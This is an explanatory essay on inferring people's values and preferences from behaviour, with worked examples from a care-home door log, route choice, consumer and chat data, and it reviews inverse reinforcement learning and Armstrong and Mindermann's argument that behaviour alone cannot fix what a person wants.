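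A correlation near zero can also hide strong motives. Skimina and colleagues describe acts that express one value for some people and the opposite value for others, so the two associations cancel out. One resident may close her door because she likes to decide things for herself, and another because her mother taught her that decent people sleep with the door shut. Among all the residents on the corridor, closed doors would then correlate with neither self-direction nor tradition, even though each woman could explain why she closes hers.

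Bardi and Schwartz suggest that norms explain why some values show so little in behaviour. Nearly everyone visits a sick friend, including people who care little about benevolence, because staying away would look bad. An observer who counts visits therefore learns little about who cares. There is little social pressure to go parachuting, so people who do it probably enjoy it.

Constraint has a similar effect, because people with different values act alike when only one option is affordable or allowed. However, it doesn't always remove the link between values and behaviour. Lee, Bardi and colleagues (2022), in *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?*, found that values and behaviour were more closely related among people who rated the value as more important. This held even for strongly constrained behaviour, such as how much people spent on clothes and shoes. An average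 over everyone can understate how much a value influences the people who hold it most strongly, but an observer doesn't know who those people are until she has estimated their values.

Habit causes a different problem, because people often keep doing something after their reason for it has gone. A woman may have started closing her bedroom door when she had a snoring lodger in 1970 and never stopped. An observer who sees the door closed thirty nights in a row may then be seeing the result of a single decision made fifty years ago. The observer learns most when something disturbs the routine, such as a move to another room or a broken latch, because the woman then has to choose again.

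### Purchases, messages and pictures

Digital records can cover thousands of people without an observer being present. But a company usually keeps only what it needs to run a service, which seldom includes the options people considered or their reasons for choosing as they did.

*Behavior2Value* (Hou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses data on 5,440 purchases from Taobao, a large Chinese shopping platform. For each purchase, the data include everything the shopper did in the same product category during the preceding day, such as searching, reading reviews and checking coupons, with an average of 341 actions. This is much more informative than a list of purchases because it includes products the shopper considered and rejected. The task was to identify which of 28 consumer values, such as price sensitivity or brand trust, the behaviour leading up to each purchase displayed.

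Hou and colleagues trained a small language model to consider one value at a time and decide whether the record supported it, failed to support it, or contained too little evidence. The model named the main value correctly in 65.2% of cases, compared with 60.3% when it was trained without the third answer. The best general-purpose model in the comparison reached 63.2%, so the advantage on the main value was small. The 34% improvement they emphasise corresponds to the average gain on six measures of how well a model finds all the values in an episode. Much of that gain came from recognising rarer values.

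"Correctly" here means in agreement with three psychologists who had discussed each test episode until they reached a consensus, but nobody asked the shoppers. Someone who reads reviews for an hour may be cautious by nature, or may be buying a gift for someone who is hard to please. Hou and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and point out that an expensive purchase doesn't prove that the buyer is indifferent to price. The data also contain only completed purchases. They leave out a person who looked at six coats and decided to keep her old one, though her decision may be better evidence of her values than most of the orders are of other shoppers' values.

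*Value Faces* (Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) shows participants the values that a language model infers from their chats. The study collected 79 chat logs from 18 people, each log covering their conversations with one person or group. The software splits a log wherever more than two hours pass between messages. The model then rates how strongly the participant expresses each of Schwartz's ten values in each section, from 1 to 5, or marks that there is no evidence. In early trials without the no-evidence option, models gave low ratings to values that had not come up. The software averages the ratings into a separate profile for each relationship, giving more weight to revealing conversations than to routine ones, such as arranging lunch.

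In one test, the software had to match new conversations to the right relationship using only the value profiles. It succeeded in 36.8% of cases, against 23.0% by chance. In another, participants said, before seeing any results, whether they showed a value, such as achievement, more towards one contact than another. Excluding neutral answers, they agreed with the software about which contact in 71.2% of cases, compared with about half by guessing. The questions covered only the largest differences the software had found for each person, so agreement on smaller differences would probably be lower.

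In the interviews, participants explained the differences. One had led one group project and been an ordinary member of another. His messages showed more power and less benevolence in the project he led, which he put down to having to direct people. Another showed a lot of achievement in a group about finishing video games as fast as possible, where there was little else to talk about. An observer with only one of these logs would have attributed the effects of a role or a topic to the participant's personality.

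Participants also found mistakes. The model had taken a joke between a man and his mother literally and given him a low score for universalism. Another man phoned his father about anything important, so their messages covered only less important things. Koo and colleagues therefore call what they measure "demonstrated values" and don't treat it as an estimate of a person's underlying values. Their participants were mostly students, with a median age of 19.5. Some people in the pilot sessions held back conversations they considered too sensitive, which may have been the most important ones.

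A photograph of a room can show what logs leave out, such as who is there and what state they are in. Abbo and Belpaeme (2025), in *Vision Language Models as Values Detectors*, tested this with 12 computer-generated scenes from homes, such as a child crying alone in a bedroom. They asked 14 people to identify the relevant element in each picture and asked five image-reading models what needed attention. For a picture of a man crouched crying in a shower, one model's answer emphasized the importance of keeping the bathroom clean. The best model matched the most common human answer 42% of the time, and the differences between the models could have been due to chance.

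These models were available in May 2024, so the score is weak evidence about current ones. The problem with the human answers would remain with newer models. For a picture of a family sitting apart in silence with their phones, the most common comment was that the image looked deformed. For a picture of a woman who had slipped in the bathroom, most people mentioned only the woman or her position, while most of the models expressed concern for her health. Abbo and Belpaeme's scoring counted that as a mismatch. Neither the people nor the models had been asked about values, so the experiment measured what stood out in the pictures. A better prompt would name the values.

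*Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026) sets out a more careful procedure for pictures produced by AI systems. Three models first propose what would count as visible evidence of a value, either from a description of the scenario before seeing any picture or from the picture itself. Several models then check whether the evidence is present and whether it supports the value, and the majority decides. Deciding beforehand what counts as evidence makes pictures comparable, while looking at each picture first can reveal evidence nobody expected. Human observers face the same choice when they design a record sheet. The majority can still be wrong if the models learned the same associations. In the care home, this approach would also need a camera in the bedroom, which harms the value it is supposed to detect.

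### Forty nights on the corridor

Suppose the log for one resident's door covers 40 nights, and she closed the door on 28 of them. The staff's notes show that they had fixed it open on ten of the other nights, after the fall down the corridor, so she had a choice on only 30 nights. She closed the door on 93% of those. The log alone would give 70%, which looks like a moderate preference.

The higher figure correctly measures how often she closes the door when she can. What she would have done on the ten missing nights is less certain, because they came just after a fall, when she may have been frightened herself. Her rate over all 40 nights would be 70% if she would have left the door open on all ten, and 95% if she would have closed it every time. The log doesn't contain the information needed to narrow that range, but somebody could ask her what she would have done.

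The 93% figure also doesn't measure how much she cares, because a strong wish for privacy and an old habit would give the same figure. Fitting a mathematical model to the 30 nights wouldn't help much, since the drawbacks of opening and closing the door hardly varied. The sensor also recorded the door's position but not who moved it, so if the evening carer shuts every door that isn't fixed open, most of the 28 nights are evidence about the carer.

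The two nights when she left her door open may be more informative than the 28 when she closed it. Suppose both fell in the week when the neighbour who wanders at night was in hospital. That would suggest she closes the door to keep him out. The home defines safety as somebody noticing a fall, which doesn't cover this concern for security. But she would still have closed the door on the other five nights of that week, so the interviewer should ask her about the neighbour before anyone changes the list.

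## Calculating value priorities from recorded choices

Drivers' choices of route are easier to learn from than a resident's choices about her door, because routes differ in time and fuel, and each trip shows how much of one a driver will give up for the other. The main method for calculating priorities from such records is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour.

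### From behaviour to reward

The method takes its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error to get the highest score it can. A state is the situation someone is in, such as the stretch of road a driver is on. An action is something she can do there, such as turning left at the next junction, and it leads to a new state. A reward function assigns a number to each state, or to each action in a state, representing what she is trying to achieve. These numbers add up along the route, so a slow street can be worth taking if it leads to a fast road. A policy is a rule for what to do in every state.

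In ordinary reinforcement learning, the programmer writes the reward function and the computer looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. Ng and Russell (2000) reversed this problem in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, starting from optimal behaviour and looking for the reward function behind it. They wanted to teach machines skills by example and to find out what natural systems are optimising. Arora and Doshi's (2018) survey describes the task as modelling another agent's preferences from its behaviour, so that nobody has to write the reward function by hand.

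A program can copy a person's behaviour or infer the reward behind it. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* repeats Ng and Russell's argument for inferring the reward, which is that a reward function is the most "succinct, robust, and transferable" definition of a task. If roadworks close a street, a program that has inferred that a driver is saving fuel can plan another route, but one that has only memorised her turns cannot.

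Ng and Russell first rule out any reward function under which, in some state, another action would have led to a higher total reward than the expert's. This leaves too many candidates, including a reward of zero everywhere, which always passes because it makes all actions equally good. Ng and Russell therefore prefer reward functions under which the expert's actions beat the alternatives by a wide margin. This is a sensible convention, but the expert's behaviour doesn't show that the expert's own values fit it.

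### Better options, chosen more often

If people always chose the best option, a single wrong turn would rule out a driver's true reward function. Most later work therefore allows for mistakes and assumes that people make more of them when the options are nearly equal. For two options with total rewards *R*₁ and *R*₂, the usual formula is

P(option 2) = exp(*R*₂) / (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂))

where exp is the exponential function. If the totals are equal, each option has a 50% chance. If option 2 is ahead by 1, its chance is 73%, and if it is ahead by 3, 95%. With more options, the bottom of the fraction gets one more term for each. For a sequence of actions, as Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) explain in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, *R* includes the reward expected from everything that follows an action as well as from the action itself.

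The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the two-option version in 1952 to rank things by comparing them in pairs. To use it on a driver's record, a researcher takes a candidate reward function, calculates how probable it makes the recorded choices, and adjusts it until that probability is as high as possible.

The size of the rewards matters as well as their order. If we multiply them all by ten, the same option stays best, but a lead of 0.2 becomes 2, and the chance of choosing that option rises from 55% to 88%. The overall size of the rewards therefore represents how reliably someone acts on her preferences, which are given by the ratios between rewards.

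The formula is a simple model of the planner, the process by which a person turns what she wants into what she does. It treats errors as random, which suits a driver who misjudges the traffic but not one who avoids a good road every day because she once had an accident there. The formula would count her detours as a preference, and we can't tell from her behaviour alone whether that is right.

### Keeping the values named

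A reward function learned in this way gives one number per situation, so it may score the motorway highly without showing whether the driver likes it for its speed, its fuel economy or its lack of cyclists. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) divides the calculation into two steps so that each value stays labelled.

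Their example has two routes across a city. Each route's efficiency score depends on travel time and its sustainability score on fuel. Both scores are negative because they measure the time and fuel used, so a score closer to zero is better.

| | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total with weights 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route 1, through the centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Route 2, by motorway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

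The two middle columns are the grounding, and the weights are the driver's value system. For route 1 the total is 2 × (−1.8) + 1 × (−2.0) = −5.6. Route 2 has a better total, even though this driver gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability, because it is only a little slower and saves a lot of fuel. An observer who inferred her top priority from this choice would wrongly conclude that it was sustainability.

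The first step is to learn the grounding. Experts compare pairs of routes on one value at a time and state how much better one is than the other, as a number *y* between 0 and 1. In the ideal case, *y* follows the same formula as the noisy choices, with the routes' scores on that value in place of the rewards. For sustainability, comparing route 2 with route 1 gives *y* = 0.69. Inverting the formula, log(*y* / (1 − *y*)) recovers the gap of 0.8 between the two scores. The comparison determines only the gap, but the gap is enough because adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change any choice.

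An expert who said only that route 2 is greener would leave out the size of the gap, the 0.8, which matters when fuel has to be weighed against time. Few people can judge such a number directly, so Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest asking them to rate each route on a scale and calculating *y* from the ratings. A neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, then learns to predict the scores from features of the roads, so it can also score routes that nobody has compared.

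Comparisons can show how the options a person doesn't choose rank against each other, which behaviour can't. If someone trying to save fuel always takes road A rather than B or C, any grounding that ranks A highest fits, whatever the order of B and C. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) call learning values from behaviour traces alone risky for the same reason in a related paper, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*. A system built on such traces might recognise the best option but be unable to tell a poor one from a terrible one.

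In the second step, the computer uses inverse reinforcement learning to learn each person's weights from her behaviour. It starts with arbitrary weights, calculates how often someone with those weights would take each action in each state, and compares these frequencies with the person's own. If she uses economical roads more often than predicted, it raises the weight on sustainability. It repeats the calculation until the predicted and observed frequencies match as closely as they can.

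### What the method takes for granted

Calculating value priorities from recorded choices requires an existing list of the relevant values, which the people studied must understand in roughly the same way. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues consider this shared understanding realistic in some settings, such as medicine, but doubtful in a multicultural society. It would also be doubtful in the care home if residents and carers disagreed about how much privacy a resident loses when a door is left ajar.

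The scores for each step must also add up to the score for the whole sequence. Fuel use adds up this way, but for a resident who needs her rest, being woken four times in one night may be much worse than being woken once on each of four nights.

The model also requires each person's value system to be a weighted sum with no negative weights, so a large enough gain in any value with a positive weight can always make up for a loss in another. It therefore cannot represent a resident who refuses to have her door open while she undresses, however much safer that would make her. The nearest approximation is a very high weight on privacy, which would wrongly predict that she also insists on a closed door while she reads.

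Finally, the method works only if people choose mainly by their values and other considerations only break ties. This is the hardest assumption to accept for people, as opposed to software, because habit, social norms and money decide many choices even when a person's values clearly favour one option. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge this restriction and suggest that their model could become one module in a broader model of human behaviour.

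### How much one trip reveals

Suppose we know the grounding and see the driver take route 2. Let *w* be efficiency's share of the total weight, so that sustainability has 1 − *w*. Compared with route 1, route 2 loses 0.3 on efficiency and gains 0.8 on sustainability. She prefers it if

0.8 × (1 − *w*) > 0.3 × *w*

which means that *w* is below 0.8/1.1, or about 0.73. Her share of 2/3 satisfies this, but so does every smaller one. The choice fits a driver who ignores time altogether, and equally one who cares about it more than two and a half times as much as about fuel.

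A second trip can set a lower limit. If route 3 scores −1.5 on efficiency and −1.8 on sustainability, and route 4 scores −2.1 and −1.2, then route 3 is better by 0.6 on efficiency and worse by 0.6 on sustainability. Choosing it shows that *w* is above 0.5. Together, the two trips put efficiency's share between 0.5 and 0.73. A third pair would narrow this range only if its break-even point lay inside it, and a pair in which one route is better on both values would add nothing. Researchers who design the choices can look for useful pairs, but those who work from a log are limited to the routes that were available in the city.

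The range also depends on the grounding. If the expert had put *y* for sustainability at 0.75 instead of 0.69, the gap would be 1.1 instead of 0.8, and the upper limit would rise from 0.73 to 0.79. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that units matter too. If we measured fuel in units twice as large, the sustainability scores of routes 1 and 2 would be −1.0 and −0.6. Weights of 2 and 1 would then give −4.6 and −4.8, so route 1 would score higher. "Twice as important" has no meaning until the units are fixed, so weights from two studies are comparable only if the studies used the same grounding.

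All these limits assume the driver makes no mistakes. Under the noisy-choice formula, with weights of 2 and 1, route 2 leads by only 0.2, so she takes it on 55% of trips. A driver who put the same total weight of 3 entirely on efficiency would still take it on 29% of trips, so one trip by motorway does not rule out any set of weights.

To see how little it adds, suppose that before the first trip we think every share from 0 to 1 equally likely.

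| Observed | Claim about efficiency's share | Probability before | After, without mistakes | After, with noisy choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route 2 over route 1 | Below 0.73 | 73% | 100% | 84% |
| The same, and route 3 over route 4 | Between 0.5 and 0.73 | 23% | 100% | 28% |

The two trips that seemed to identify her priorities have raised the probability of the right range by five percentage points. More trips would help, but slowly. A driver with the same total weight divided equally would take route 2 on 68% of trips, compared with 55% for our driver. That difference would reach twice the usual chance variation after about 60 trips, provided her priorities stayed the same throughout.

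The more consistently a driver chooses, the more each trip reveals about her priorities. But the researcher has to estimate her consistency from the same record of trips, and overestimating it produces a narrow range for those priorities that may well be wrong.

### Firefighters and a road network

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested their method on two simulations, in which they knew the true weights and could check the answers.

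In one simulation, a firefighter deals with a fire in a tall building. The two values are professionalism, which means following good practice, and proximity, which means saving as many lives as possible even at great personal risk. When the fire is severe and the firefighter has poor information, evacuating people promotes proximity but harms professionalism. The simulation has 1,200 possible states, and the firefighter plans 50 actions ahead.

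From 10,000 comparisons between sequences of actions, the program learned a grounding that ordered new pairs correctly in more than 98% of cases, whichever weights the researchers used to combine the values. The researchers then simulated six firefighters, from one who cared only about proximity to one who cared only about professionalism. The program recovered their weights to within 0.002, estimating weights of 0.4 and 0.6, for example, as 0.401 and 0.601.

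The other simulation uses 714 road segments from the Shanghai network, with drivers who care about sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The program learned the grounding almost perfectly from 7,000 comparisons. Its weights reproduced the routes of all ten simulated drivers exactly, apart from ties between equally good routes. Several of the weights were nevertheless wrong:

| True weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Learned weights | Random pairs of routes ranked correctly |
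|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |
| 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.127, 0.695, 0.178 | 98.3% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.335, 0.351, 0.314 | 98.3% |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.009, 0.982, 0.009 | 99.8% |

The driver in the top row gives no weight to sustainability, yet the program gave it 15% of the weight and cut the weight on efficiency by a third. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues explain that fast roads in this network also tend to save fuel. Drivers who want to save time therefore often take the same roads as drivers who want to save fuel, and the program can shift weight from one value to the other without changing any route.

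As long as the roads stay the same, the mistake does little harm to route recommendations. If the city filled with electric cars and the link between speed and fuel disappeared, the learned weights would start to produce different routes from the true ones. Even before then, anyone who reads the weights as a description of the driver would wrongly conclude that she cares about the environment.

These conditions were also much easier than real ones. The simulated people obeyed every assumption of the model because the researchers had programmed them to. The comparisons included exact degrees calculated from the true scores, which no human expert could supply. In the second step, the program worked from each simulated person's complete policy rather than recorded trips, so it had access to what she would do even in situations that never arose. The near-perfect firefighter result shows that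 the algorithm works when its assumptions hold. I expect the road network's difficulty to be typical in ordinary life, where different values often favour the same choice.

### Choices made by real people

The same group had already tried a simpler version on real data in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025). They used a survey in which 388 Swiss train travellers made nine choices, each between two routes. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and the interval between trains. The researchers assumed that three values guided the choices: saving time, saving money and comfort.

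A single set of weights for everyone matched 80.7% of the choices, but it put practically all the weight on comfort. The researchers suspect that this was because of how they had grounded comfort. They counted a route as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and more frequent trains. In the 28% of cases where one route was better on only one of the two, they left the definition of comfort to be set by the program, which could fit it to the choices. This improves prediction but makes the weight on comfort poor evidence of whether travellers care about it.

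With three groups instead of one, the match rose to 84.5%. The comfort-first group had about 262 travellers, the time-first group 88 and the cost-first group 38. Business trips were more than twice as common in the time-first group as in the whole sample. The program had no information about the trips' purpose, so this is some independent evidence that the groups are real. But the difference may reflect the travellers' circumstances more than their values, because someone whose employer pays for the ticket and expects her at ten has good reason to put time first on that trip.

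Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, used inverse reinforcement learning to study altruism. According to the preprint, *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023), White and Latino participants made onion soup in a video game and could give onions away to help another player. Latino participants gave away more onions on average, and the researchers inferred a separate reward function from each group's play.

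Players sacrificed something each time they gave away an onion, so the game is better evidence of generosity than asking people how generous they are. But it measures only one kind of help in one game, and a group's average is a poor guide to any one member. The University of Washington (2025), where most of the team work, described the study as a proof of concept that still needs testing with more cultural groups, competing sets of values and more complicated problems.

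### A room as a record of choices

Even when nobody has recorded people's choices, the results of those choices may remain. Shah and colleagues proposed in 2019 that a robot could learn what people value from how they have left their surroundings. In their example, Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door but forgets to tell it not to break the vase on the way. The vase breaks easily, and Alice has been walking around the room for some time, so if it is still whole, she has probably been taking care not to knock it over.

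The calculation is inverse reinforcement learning without a record of Alice's actions. For each candidate reward function, the program considers every way Alice could have acted before the robot arrived, and uses the noisy-choice formula to calculate how probable each one is. It then adds up the probabilities of the histories that end with the room in its current state. An unbroken vase is much more probable if Alice's reward function penalises breaking it, so the program infers such a penalty. Carpets look the same whether or not anyone likes walking on them, so the room provides almost no evidence about that preference.

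Shah and colleagues tested whether a program could infer people's preferences from the state of small simulated rooms. The robot avoided a vase in one room and left a moving toy train undamaged in another. The program inferred from two apples in a basket near some trees that Alice, the simulated human, wanted apples picked, and the robot went on picking them. When a battery was missing and the toy train was still running, the program inferred that using up batteries to power the train was acceptable. Two older methods, which penalise any large change to the surroundings, couldn't solve the harder version of the battery task.

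The method failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. The unbroken vase was then no evidence that she cared about it, and the robot broke it. Oddly, the method worked better when it wasn't given Alice's starting point, because it then also considered starting points from which she would have had to walk around the vase.

The inference also depends on how long the program assumes Alice has been there. The longer a vase has survived, the stronger the evidence that she protects it. But if she has only two apples after a hundred steps, that suggests she hardly cares about apples, since she had time to pick many more. Some preferences leave no such evidence. Shah and colleagues point out that people want oxygen in the air, but nobody put it there, so the method wouldn't detect this preference.

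The 2019 version needed a complete description of how the room works, a handwritten list of relevant features, and a world small enough to go through every possible past. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) removed the need to go through every past. They trained neural networks to pick out the relevant features and to work backwards from a state to the actions that probably led to it. In a physics simulator, their program could reproduce a particular skill of a simulated robot from a single state sampled while another program was performing it. This is a much harder technical problem than the vase example, but it involves only movement, so we still don't know whether the method could find out what people care about in a real home.

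Such a method would have to account for who made each choice and why. In a care home, a rolled-up towel along the bottom of a resident's bedroom door suggests that the corridor light bothers her, even if nobody has kept a log. But a carer may have put it there after noticing a draught.

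## Why one pattern of behaviour fits many different values

The noisy-choice formula would wrongly count a driver's fear of a road where she once had an accident as a preference. Correcting this would require knowing her planner, which nobody can observe directly. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) concluded that when people's planner is unknown, their behaviour reveals nothing about their wants without further assumptions.

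### Three kinds of ambiguity

Several reward functions can fit the same behaviour for three reasons, and more data cures only one of them.

Rescaling is the harmless ambiguity. Collecting more data won't let us distinguish a driver's rewards from the same rewards doubled, but we don't need to, because both versions rank her options in the same order.

The observer may also have seen too few situations, as in the Shanghai simulation, where fast roads tended to save fuel. More data helps if it comes from places where the fastest route often isn't the one that uses the least fuel. In theory, watching a perfectly rational driver under every possible arrangement of roads and traffic would remove this ambiguity.

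Unknown irrationality is harder to deal with. A driver may take the motorway because she likes it, or because she always overestimates the traffic in the city centre. Watching her drive in more cities may not settle which, because every new choice comes from the same unknown decision process. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this ambiguity remains even if the observer knows exactly what she would do in every situation.

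### Any want fits if the planner is free

In their analysis, an explanation of someone's behaviour consists of a reward function and a planner that turns it into that behaviour. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the observed behaviour.

Suppose a care-home resident closes her door. Each of these pairs explains it perfectly:

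| Planner | Reward for closing | Reward for leaving open | What a helpful assistant would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: closes the door whatever she wants | 0 | 0 | Anything |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | Close the door |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | Open the door |

Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs degenerate. The same method works for a lifetime of choices if the reward is one point for whatever the person does in each situation, or minus one point if the planner is anti-greedy. The door log contains no evidence against the last row, but we reject it because we assume that people usually try to get what they want.

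An assistant that acts on the wrong pair can do a lot of harm. Regret measures this harm as the reward the person would have got from the best possible action, minus the reward she actually got. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result that Everitt and colleagues proved for AI systems with corrupted reward signals. Whatever the assistant does, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half of the worst possible.

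An example with one door shows where the half comes from. Suppose each position of the door is worth between −1 and 1 to the resident. The worst possible regret is 2, when the assistant chooses a position worth −1 and the other is worth 1. An assistant that always closes the door risks the full 2, because the resident might want it open. If it tosses a coin instead, its expected regret is at most 1, and no other policy can guarantee less. These figures are for the worst case, and we can't work out how likely that case is without knowing which reward functions are plausible, which we can't learn from the log.

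### Why the simplest explanation does not help

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output. Here the output is the planner and the reward function together.

Any pair that fits a person's behaviour must contain all the information in that behaviour, because running the planner on the reward function reproduces it. So no pair can be much shorter than the behaviour. The degenerate pairs are hardly any longer, because they add only a short instruction to a program for the behaviour, such as "ignore the rewards and do this" or "give one point for doing this". They are therefore among the simplest explanations.

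Reversing an explanation adds little complexity. If we put a minus sign in front of the reward function and have the planner do the opposite of what it did before, the behaviour stays the same. We therefore can't distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite by choosing the simpler explanation.

The argument is only partly formal. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the true explanation is the single character 0 and every other explanation is very long. Armstrong and Mindermann rule out such languages by requiring that the operations above need only short programs, but how short is a matter of intuition.

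They also conjecture that the explanation people would endorse is more complex than the degenerate ones. They argue that a full account of human bias would have to explain many details, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, across cultures and even with their own earlier judgements.

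The main conclusion doesn't depend much on this conjecture. Even if the explanation we endorse were the simplest, the degenerate ones would be nearly as simple, so Occam's razor would favour it only slightly. Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Penalising slow programs doesn't remove the problem, although Armstrong and Mindermann only sketch the proof. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes the three pairs in the table, but it allows mixtures, such as one that describes a person as indifferent in some situations and greedy in others.

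### Normative assumptions

People still work out what others want all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation. These normative assumptions, as they call them, concern which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational. One is that people usually try to get what they want, which is enough to exclude the anti-greedy planner. A stronger assumption, and one that is easier to dispute, is that regret the next morning counts for more than a choice at midnight.

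Their example is a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two missing tens. Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice decides to call. She may want to win his money and think, based on the cards, that she is probably ahead. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he has the tens. Both explanations fit her call, even though their reward functions are exact opposites.

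If we could read the procedure in Alice's head, we could see whether she was estimating her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But we would first have to know which parts of her brain represent the cards and which represent the chance of winning. In practice, we would watch what she does when she knows Bob's hand. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this works, but they argue that it works only because we already make many normative assumptions about other people.

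Several groups of researchers have therefore tried to find assumptions that are realistic and still strong enough to be useful.

### Modelling known errors

If we know what kinds of mistakes people make, we can build them into the planner. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for false beliefs and temptation. It represents temptation by hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward *d* steps away counts for 1/(1 + *kd*) of its value, where *k* measures impatience. With *k* = 1 and one step per day, someone prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, which feels like $55. She also prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, since these feel like $3.44 and $3.23. On day 30, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

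In one test case, people walk across a small town to lunch. The shortest way to the vegetarian café passes a doughnut shop. Alice goes that way, meaning to reach the café, and ends up eating doughnuts. Beth foresees the temptation and takes a longer route. The program calculates the probability of many combinations of tastes, beliefs, impatience and randomness, given the route someone takes. For example, if a noodle shop on Beth's route is closed, she may have set out for noodles without knowing it was shut.

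The program was then given three lunches by one person, two at the doughnut shop and one at the café. It put the probability that this person preferred the café at 0.59. A version that did not model temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts and had to treat the café trip as a random error. Of 50 people who judged the same three lunches, 54% thought the person preferred the café. Evans and colleagues count this as support for their model, but the margin of error was 7 points, so the judges were close to evenly split. A match between two uncertain judgements is weaker evidence than agreement on a clear case would be.

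The method also assumes that the real cause of the behaviour is on the list of errors. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. She probably underestimated the work, as people often do. A program with only impatience on its list might infer that she enjoys long nights of writing, and delete her draft so that she could write it again.

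Even with the right list, someone has to decide which preference counts. Evans and colleagues choose the one the person would have without discounting. But the wish for a doughnut she feels at the shop door is also real, and we can't tell from her route which of the two should guide an assistant.

Errors can also help an observer who knows about them to infer a person's values. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person keeps away from a hole, whichever reward she prefers, so an observer can't infer her preference from her route. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the observer can tell what she wants.

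### Learning the errors from data

Shah and colleagues wanted to avoid guessing which errors people make, so they had a neural network learn the planner as well. Their simulated people moved around small grids containing good and bad squares. For example, a short-sighted one noticed only nearby rewards, and an overconfident one underestimated the risk of slipping into a bad square.

To escape Armstrong and Mindermann's result, they assumed that each person plans in the same way in similar grids. They then added one of two further assumptions. Either the program knew what the person wanted in some of the grids, or the person was close to optimal, in which case the network started as a copy of an optimal planner. These are the results for a simulated person who in fact planned optimally:

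| Treatment of the planner | Share of possible reward when acting on the inferred wants | Actions predicted correctly in new layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed to be optimal | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Assumed to follow the noisy-choice formula | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Learned from grids with known wants | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Learned, starting from optimal | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Learned, with no such start | 2.6% | 72.4% |

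The network in the bottom row predicted actions best but was almost useless for finding out what the person wanted. It scored 2.6% on wants for all 12 simulated people, which suggests that everything it learned went into the planner, much as with the indifferent planner at the bedroom door.

Learning helped when one of the further assumptions was made. Averaged over all 12 people, the version with some known wants achieved 89.5%, compared with 79.7% for assuming noisy choices and 67.0% for assuming optimal ones. But neural networks plan imprecisely. An exact planner written by hand reached 98.1% for the optimal person, and it also beat the learned planners for everyone whose errors were purely systematic. The exact planner fell below 10% for some of those who also made random errors.

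Both assumptions are hard to justify for real people. We may be confident about a few things people want, for example that a resident who has fallen and rings the bell wants help. But she may not make decisions about her door in the same way, and Shah and colleagues concede that people probably have different biases in different tasks.

### How wrong a model can be

Every model of human planning is partly wrong, so it matters how much error the results can tolerate. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked this out for the common models, assuming unlimited data. A model that assumes optimal choices tolerates no error. The noisy-choice formula identifies the best course of action as long as the person takes the best action more often than any other. It also recovers the person's whole ranking of courses of action if it is wrong only about how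 consistently they choose.

Under all the common models, a mistake about how much the person discounts the future, or about what her actions lead to, can make the inferred wants wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure this error on a scale from 0, where the inferred and true reward functions rank all courses of action alike, to 1. They show that a mistake about the discount rate, however small, can produce an error as large as 0.5, at which point the two reward functions have little in common.

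As an artificial example, suppose a reward function includes 950 points for entering a room and a penalty of 1,000 points for leaving it one step later. Someone who values the next step at 95% of the present counts the penalty as 950 when she enters, so the two cancel. She behaves as if neither existed, and a program that uses this rate can add both to her reward function without changing how well it fits her behaviour. If her true rate is 96%, the penalty counts as 960, and entering the room gives her a net loss of 10 points. If the reward and penalty are both a million times larger, the net loss outweighs everything else she cares about.

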